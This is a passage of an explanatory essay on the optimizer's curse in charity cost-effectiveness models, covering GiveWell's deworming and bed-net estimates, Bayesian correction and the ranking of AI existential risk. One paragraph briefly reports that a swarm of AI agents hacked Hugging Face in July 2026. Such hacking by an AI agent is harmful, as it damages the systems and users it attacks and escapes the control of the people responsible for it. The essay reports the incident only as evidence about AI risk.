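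In 2019, when a reader asked GiveWell about Smith's essay, it replied that it had looked the year before for ways to adjust its models for the curse and had found nothing promising. It had instead asked its adviser David Roodman to reassess the deworming evidence independently, consulted sceptical researchers, and funded studies that might prove it wrong. Smith was particularly doubtful about deworming in places where most children have light infections with whipworm or roundworm. For those places, he thought someone who distrusted such models would survey experts and probably end up funding a different health programme.

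Outside criticism did later change the estimate. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the income benefits should fade over time, whereas GiveWell had held them constant. GiveWell expected the change to lower its deworming estimate by 10% to 30%, and thought it would have affected $2 million to $8 million of funding. Multiplying the trial result by 0.13 could not have fixed the mistake, because it was in how the model extended the benefit over a lifetime.

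### Ranking by a low percentile

That critique helped prompt GiveWell to offer prizes for criticism of its models. In December 2022, Noah Haber's entry, *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, shared first place out of 49. It argued that GiveWell was probably giving too much to uncertain programmes. Haber recommended replacing the single best guess for each important input with a probability distribution, then running a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the cost-effectiveness, and repeats this thousands of times to show how much the result varies. GiveWell would then rank programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, which a programme has an 80% chance of exceeding.

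Ranking by a low percentile penalises uncertainty, but by the wrong amount. In a normal distribution, the 20th percentile is about 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The well-tested project, with an estimate of 250 and an error spread of 50, would score 208. The speculative project, with an estimate of 600 and an error spread of 200, would score 432 and still rank first, although the Bayesian correction reduces it to 120. To reverse the order, the funder would have to rank by about the first percentile. The rule would also give 432 to the speculative project from the more varied class, which is really worth 480, because the rule ignores how much true values differ. The funder still needs a prior to account for that, even though the rule doesn't require stating one.

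Salisbury rejected the proposal mainly because GiveWell's inputs already contain sceptical adjustments, so ranking by a low percentile would twice penalise programmes such as deworming. He conceded that GiveWell could remove those adjustments, run the simulation on the raw data, and then shrink each final estimate towards a prior for that programme. But he thought people had better intuitions about a plausible effect on income than about a plausible cost-effectiveness figure. An adjustment at the end would also make it easier to miss a bad input.

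This is a reasonable argument for correcting inputs, but careful best guesses for every input don't always combine into a correct expected value. A commenter on the contest results imagined a text message reminder worth $2 that costs either 10 cents or $1 to send. Dividing $2 by the average cost gives a benefit of about 3.6 times the cost, while averaging the two possible ratios gives 11. The problem may be small for GiveWell, since the average estimates barely changed when Sam Nolan, Hannah Rokebrand and Tanae Rao put distributions on all the inputs to its models.

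A more serious problem is that analysts may forget to be sceptical. Salisbury found that GiveWell had done this when estimating mosquitoes' resistance to the insecticide on bed nets. The data came from tests that expose mosquitoes to insecticide and count how many die, and in many countries the results ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell simply averaged each country's tests, so it cut its estimate of the nets' effectiveness by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. Other things being equal, this made its estimate for a net in Nigeria more than twice as high. Salisbury thought that the data were probably mostly noise and that GiveWell might be sending too little money to Chad.

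GiveWell does have many comparable options here. Resistance in one country helps predict resistance in neighbouring countries, so analysts can estimate a prior from the regional data and shrink each country's figure towards it. Salisbury proposed doing this or using an existing Bayesian map. This method helps much less with deworming, where there is one trial and no set of similar trials to compare it with.

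Salisbury found another suspicious input in the estimates for rotavirus vaccine. GiveWell's figures implied that the virus caused 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in Bihar, India, compared with 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. He cited an Indian trial in which the vaccine cut severe rotavirus illness by 54%. The trial shows that the vaccine works in India but not what share of these deaths the virus causes, so the large gap between the regions is better evidence of a mistake.

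### Rao's recalculation

Rao later applied an explicit Bayesian correction to GiveWell's top charities in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*. Rao used a normal prior with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005, measured in benefits per dollar, where one unit of benefit is as good as doubling a person's consumption for a year. New Incentives, which offers cash incentives for childhood vaccination in Nigeria, fell from second to fourth.

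Rao also tested what happens if an analyst captures only part of the uncertainty. With an eighth of the full standard deviation for each charity, the original ranking did not change. With a quarter, New Incentives came third, and with half it was already fourth. Halving every error has the same effect as doubling the width of the prior, so New Incentives would still be fourth with a prior twice as wide as Rao's, third with one four times as wide, and back in second place with one eight times as wide.

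The result is thus less sensitive to the width of the prior than one might fear, but it has other weaknesses. Rao called the approach rough and doubted that either the prior or the estimates were normally distributed. The calculation also averaged each charity's results across all the regions where it works, which GiveWell probably doesn't do when it allocates money. Because the estimates came from models that already included sceptical adjustments, Salisbury's objection about penalising programmes twice seems to apply too. Rao has since added a note withdrawing support for some of the post's arguments, without specifying which.

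### What GiveWell publishes about uncertainty

GiveWell did accept that it should show more of its uncertainty. Salisbury planned to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs, and in some cases for the final estimate. In his example, a bed net campaign in Uganda had a best estimate of 18 times the value of cash transfers, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th of 27. These percentiles imply a 50% chance that the true figure was outside that range.

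GiveWell was slow to carry out the plan for final estimates. A forum user who reviewed its grants up to June 2024 found no investigation that modelled the uncertainty in all the inputs together. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, replied that GiveWell had published checks that vary one input at a time, but had not yet added ranges for the final estimates and should do so. Checks on single inputs can't show the total uncertainty, because several inputs may be wrong at once and GiveWell multiplies them together. Cohen promised to add the ranges for top charities and new reports, but said GiveWell still didn't plan to base its decisions on them.

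In February 2026 titotal wrote that GiveWell made no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse. GiveWell relied instead on measures such as the 0.13 multiplier for deworming and on a preference for programmes with strong evidence from randomised trials, which titotal thought might solve part of the problem. Preferring strong trials helps even if some of GiveWell's multipliers are wrong, because smaller errors in the estimates leave less to correct.

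## Deciding whether to fund speculative causes such as AI risk

Smith later wrote in the forum comments that his essay had come across mainly as a criticism of GiveWell and of certain kinds of models. He regretted this because he thought the optimizer's curse was a smaller problem in global health than in many other causes that effective altruists fund. He also named two aims he had almost completely failed to achieve. One was to argue that utilitarianism can't be the foundation of ethics. The other was to explain, without saying much about AI, why he thought it unreasonable to expect a decent chance of AGI in the near future. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

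The commenter who contrasted AI safety research with cash transfers had the same worry about uncertainty. Estimates for AI safety need a larger discount than estimates for cash transfers, but a funder has to know how much larger.

### How steep the discount should be

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky made a formal case for a very steep discount. He was partly responding to people who held that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones, since "any imaginable probability of success" would justify funding them.

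Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Someone estimates that a project is worth X, but so roughly that the error spread is also X. The shrinkage factor is then 1/(1 + X²), and

posterior mean = X/(1 + X²).

The formula reduces an estimate of 1 to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above 1, the larger the estimate, the lower its adjusted value. People who try to be cautious usually discount far less than this. Someone who allows a 99.99% chance that the entire analysis is wrong still values an estimate of one million at 100, whereas the formula reduces it to one millionth. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

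The result depends on a prior that makes enormous values practically impossible. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a project is worth 10 or more is below 1 in 10²³. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, replied under Karnofsky's post that he too moved estimates towards a prior, but he thought neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for such extreme cases.

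In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Karnofsky mentioned that his analysis also works on logarithms, which changes the answers a great deal. Suppose the median project is worth 1 and the true spread is one power of ten, so that about two thirds of projects are worth between 0.1 and 10. The table shows the results of applying the correction to the logarithms and converting back.

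| Project | Estimate | Error spread, in powers of ten | α | Median true value | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 11 |
| Speculative | 10¹⁰ | 2 | 0.2 | 100 | 834 |
| Speculative, with larger errors | 10¹⁰ | 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 47 |
| No estimate at all | none | none | 0 | 1 | 14 |

The speculative estimate shrinks from ten billion to a median of 100, a factor of 100 million, but is still higher than the estimate for the well-tested project. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to discount speculative estimates, sometimes hugely, but doesn't by itself rule out a speculative cause.

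The means are higher than the medians because a few projects are worth far more than the rest, and a funder who maximises expected value has to use the means. In the last row, this has the odd result that a project nobody has studied has a higher expected value (14) than the well-tested project (11). A funder who adopts this prior has decided in favour of speculative projects before seeing any estimates, just as a funder who adopts Karnofsky's normal prior has decided against them.

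There are also reasons to distrust the log-normal version. With an error spread of 2, an estimate as high as ten billion should occur only about 4 times in a million, so a funder who sees one should suspect that the errors are larger than assumed. A log scale also cannot represent projects that do harm. Ord pointed out this problem for health programmes, and it may be more serious for attempts to influence a new technology.

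### Ranking threats to humanity

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply the optimizer's curse to AI risk. It simulates a researcher who estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will wipe out humanity and then ranks the threats. Every threat has a true probability of at least 1 in 10 million, and threats that are ten times as probable are ten times as rare. About two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the true probability.

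In the median run, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a factor of more than 50,000. With only 10 threats on the list, the factor was about 1,000. titotal also ran a version in which half of the threats were well understood, with errors of about a factor of 10, and the other half were speculative. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, although the well-understood threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. For comparison, Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that the existential risk from AI was 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

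A commenter on the forum correctly objected that the simulation excludes seriously probable threats by assumption. Under titotal's distribution, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who starts from that assumption will conclude that an estimate of 10% for AI is almost certainly a mistake, whatever the arguments behind it. titotal concedes that the argument is most likely to fail in its choice of distribution.

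The figure of 50,000 is also a median, and the mean again differs. In the same model, a threat that the researcher estimates at 1% has a median true probability of about 3 in 10 million but a mean of about 1 in 85,000. A funder who maximises expected value should therefore divide the estimate by about 850. Even then, the expected loss would be nearly 100,000 lives among people now alive. Whether this justifies a grant depends on how much the grant would reduce the risk.

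### Three inputs to an AI-risk estimate

An estimate of the value of AI safety work multiplies at least three uncertain inputs: the chance that very powerful AI arrives soon, the chance that it then causes a disaster, and how much a grant lowers that chance. Events since 2019 have affected these inputs very differently.

Smith's doubts about the arrival of powerful AI look much weaker now than they did in 2019. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress makes it hard to defend a tiny probability of AGI arriving soon, though it doesn't show exactly when AGI will arrive. Sensible estimates of that probability should therefore no longer differ by orders of magnitude, so it is much less hazy than it was when Smith wrote.

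The probability of disaster is still very uncertain. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The extremes of a survey exaggerate the typical disagreement, but discussion doesn't seem to remove it. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that rewarded participants for persuading one another about such risks, few changed their minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but argues that nobody can forecast the risk well enough for the number to be useful.

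Recent incidents have shown that AI agents can cause damage. Ben Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that a swarm of them hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. An incident like this makes serious harm from AI more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require people to fail to contain something far worse.

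The same article reports that OpenAI called in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One of them was Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Ben Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that the early bets on AI had "aged really well". Philanthropy can evidently create expert organisations that companies later need, but nobody has measured how much these organisations lower the chance of a disaster.

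Judging by successes is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because a funder with many grants can always find some that turned out well. Smith noted that effective altruists also took whole-brain emulation, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology unusually seriously. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the AI safety movement, thought the top threat was a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected by 2015. The forecast about AI has held up much better, but a fair record of speculative forecasts has to include both.

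Settling one of the three inputs leaves most of the discount in place, because the other two still cause most of the error. Suppose each input has an independent error spread of one power of ten and the true spread is also one power of ten. The combined error spread is then √3, or about 1.7, powers of ten, and α is 0.25. An estimate of one million times the value of the median project shrinks to a median of about 32 times. If the first input becomes certain and the estimate stays the same, α rises to 0.33 and the median to 100 times.

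### Alternatives to picking the highest estimate

Smith's first suggestion for reducing such errors was to prefer opportunities that look good under several models, such as malaria nets. Randomised trials show that nets reduce deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and separate evidence supports individual steps, such as insecticide killing mosquitoes and fewer bites leading to fewer cases. Karnofsky explained that, statistically, agreement between unrelated estimates reduces the likely error.

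The speculative project in the earlier example had a true spread of 100 lives and an error spread of 200. Averaging four independent estimates would reduce the error spread to 100 and raise α from 0.2 to 0.5. But if half of the variance in each estimate's error came from a mistake common to all four, the error spread would fall only to about 158 and α would rise only to 0.29. Shared errors are a real difficulty with AI risk. titotal suspects that early overestimates spread through a close-knit community, so that later estimates repeated them. The commenter who criticised titotal's simulation replied that people from quite separate backgrounds, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had reached similar conclusions on the merits of the arguments. If so, their agreement is stronger evidence, but neither side has measured how independent the opinions are.

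Karnofsky developed the idea further in a 2014 post on what he called cluster thinking, which means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of any that is very uncertain. Under this approach, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. The opposite approach, sequence thinking, means making a best guess at each step of one model and accepting whatever follows, as in the three-input estimate of AI risk.

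Karnofsky's cluster thinking is a good defence against an estimate of ten billion that rests on a mistake, but it also ignores the size of the stakes when they are real. Berger described the original case for working on AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which is the sort of sequence thinking that Karnofsky's method would restrain. If Berger is right that the early grants were good, a strict cluster thinker might have made fewer of them.

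No way of choosing, including gut feeling, avoids the curse altogether. A commenter on Smith's essay pointed out that counting the models under which a project looks good has the same problem, since some projects will pass more tests by luck. *The Satisficer's Curse* describes an overvaluation that arises whenever someone accepts a project because its estimate clears a threshold, so funders who don't rank projects are also affected. Suppose the well-tested projects have the same spreads as before, 100 for true values and 50 for errors, and a funder backs every one with an estimate above 200 lives. The funded projects will have an average estimate of about 245 and an average true value of about 196, just below the threshold.

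Contrary to the commenter's conclusion, the curse can give a reason to prefer one method over another, because methods differ in how large their errors are. Gut feeling might do better than a model in fields where people get frequent feedback, and worse where they get none, which is always the case for human extinction.

Smith's advice to fund some work with quick results is easier to follow in AI safety now than it was in 2019. A funder can check whether a research group's tools detect misbehaviour in today's AI systems, or whether forecasts of AI progress came true. But these checks provide little evidence about the probability of extinction, and using them to estimate it would extend a model well beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

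In the comments, Smith mentioned open science and a free and open internet as ways to prepare society for problems that nobody can foresee. Such work doesn't depend on the probability of any one scenario, and it may help even if AI turns out to be harmless. But a funder still has to guess how much a grant for open science would help in a future emergency, and that guess may be as uncertain as any about AI risk. Smith's suggestion therefore doesn't make it easier to compare the grant with malaria nets.

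### Paying for better estimates

Research that reduces the errors in estimates can be worth a large share of a funder's budget. titotal imagined a funder with $100 million and 30 possible projects, whose true values have a spread of 100 lives per $1 million. If the errors in the estimates have a spread of 200, the project with the highest estimate saves about 85 lives per $1 million. If outside experts can cut that error spread to 50, the chosen project saves about 181. At that rate, $47 million saves as many lives as the full $100 million would without the experts, about 8,500. The funder could therefore spend up to $53 million on research, or nearly $1.8 million per project, before it stopped being worthwhile.

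Few studies could reduce the uncertainty about AI risk by three quarters, but in the same model, even cutting the error spread from 200 to 150 would be worth up to about 19% of the budget. The value of reducing uncertainty is the best argument for spending something on a speculative cause when its corrected estimate is low, provided the money goes to research that could change the funder's mind. It doesn't support large grants for work that would leave the funder just as uncertain.

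### Dividing the money

In titotal's tests, backing several projects to escape the curse reduced the overestimate but usually did less good than backing only the top one. If all the projects are equally uncertain, the second- and third-ranked projects also have inflated estimates, and they are worse on average than the first. With the 30 speculative projects, dividing the money equally among the top three cuts both the overestimate and the lives saved by about 18%. Spreading the money helped when one project had errors ten times as large as the others and the funder didn't know which it was.

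A better reason for large funders to spread their money is that the best opportunities in any field run out. Coefficient Giving divides its funding among several worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. In a February 2026 comment on titotal's introduction to the curse, Berger wrote that the curse was a problem for Coefficient Giving too, and "one reason among many" why he still found this approach attractive.

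Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* gives the other reasons for dividing the money and doesn't mention the curse. It describes four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The main argument is that no neutral scale exists for comparing them. Diminishing returns and the ability to change direction also favour dividing the money. However, a philanthropist has less reason to hedge than an investor because a philanthropist can't go bankrupt in the same way.

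*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows that whether a funder should divide money between causes depends on the decision rule. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, a Bayesian who maximises expected value should give everything to the cause with the highest posterior mean. Correcting for the optimizer's curse may change which cause that is, but it isn't a reason to divide the money. A funder who wants to limit the worst possible loss from backing the wrong cause will divide it. If two causes can't do harm and could save at most a and b lives per dollar respectively, this funder should give the first a share of a/(a + b).

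If the maximum is 1,000 lives saved per $1 million for AI safety and 250 for malaria, this rule gives AI safety 80% of the money. But if someone argues that AI safety could save a million lives per $1 million, malaria's share of a $100 million budget drops from $20 million to about $25,000. The split therefore depends on the most extreme guess, even though the rule was supposed to protect the funder from such guesses.

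A commenter on that post also questioned whether altruists should be so averse to risk. A funder might have to choose between a 60% chance of helping two people and a certainty of helping one of them, picked by a coin toss. A sufficiently cautious funder would choose the certainty, even though both people would prefer a 60% chance of help to the 50% chance the coin toss gives them.

Coefficient Giving avoids the problem of extreme guesses by dividing money according to how credible it finds each worldview, instead of how much good it could expect to do under each one. A higher estimate for AI safety therefore doesn't automatically take money from global health. Coefficient Giving accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), and by September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion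 that year.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a model for estimating cost-effectiveness across causes. titotal looked for a discussion of the optimizer's curse in connection with that model and found none. Any funder who ranks causes by the model's results would need to apply a separate discount for the curse. Dividing money among worldviews, as Coefficient Giving does, doesn't remove that need, because staff still have to choose among grants within each worldview. The AI grants that look best to them will include some they have overrated.
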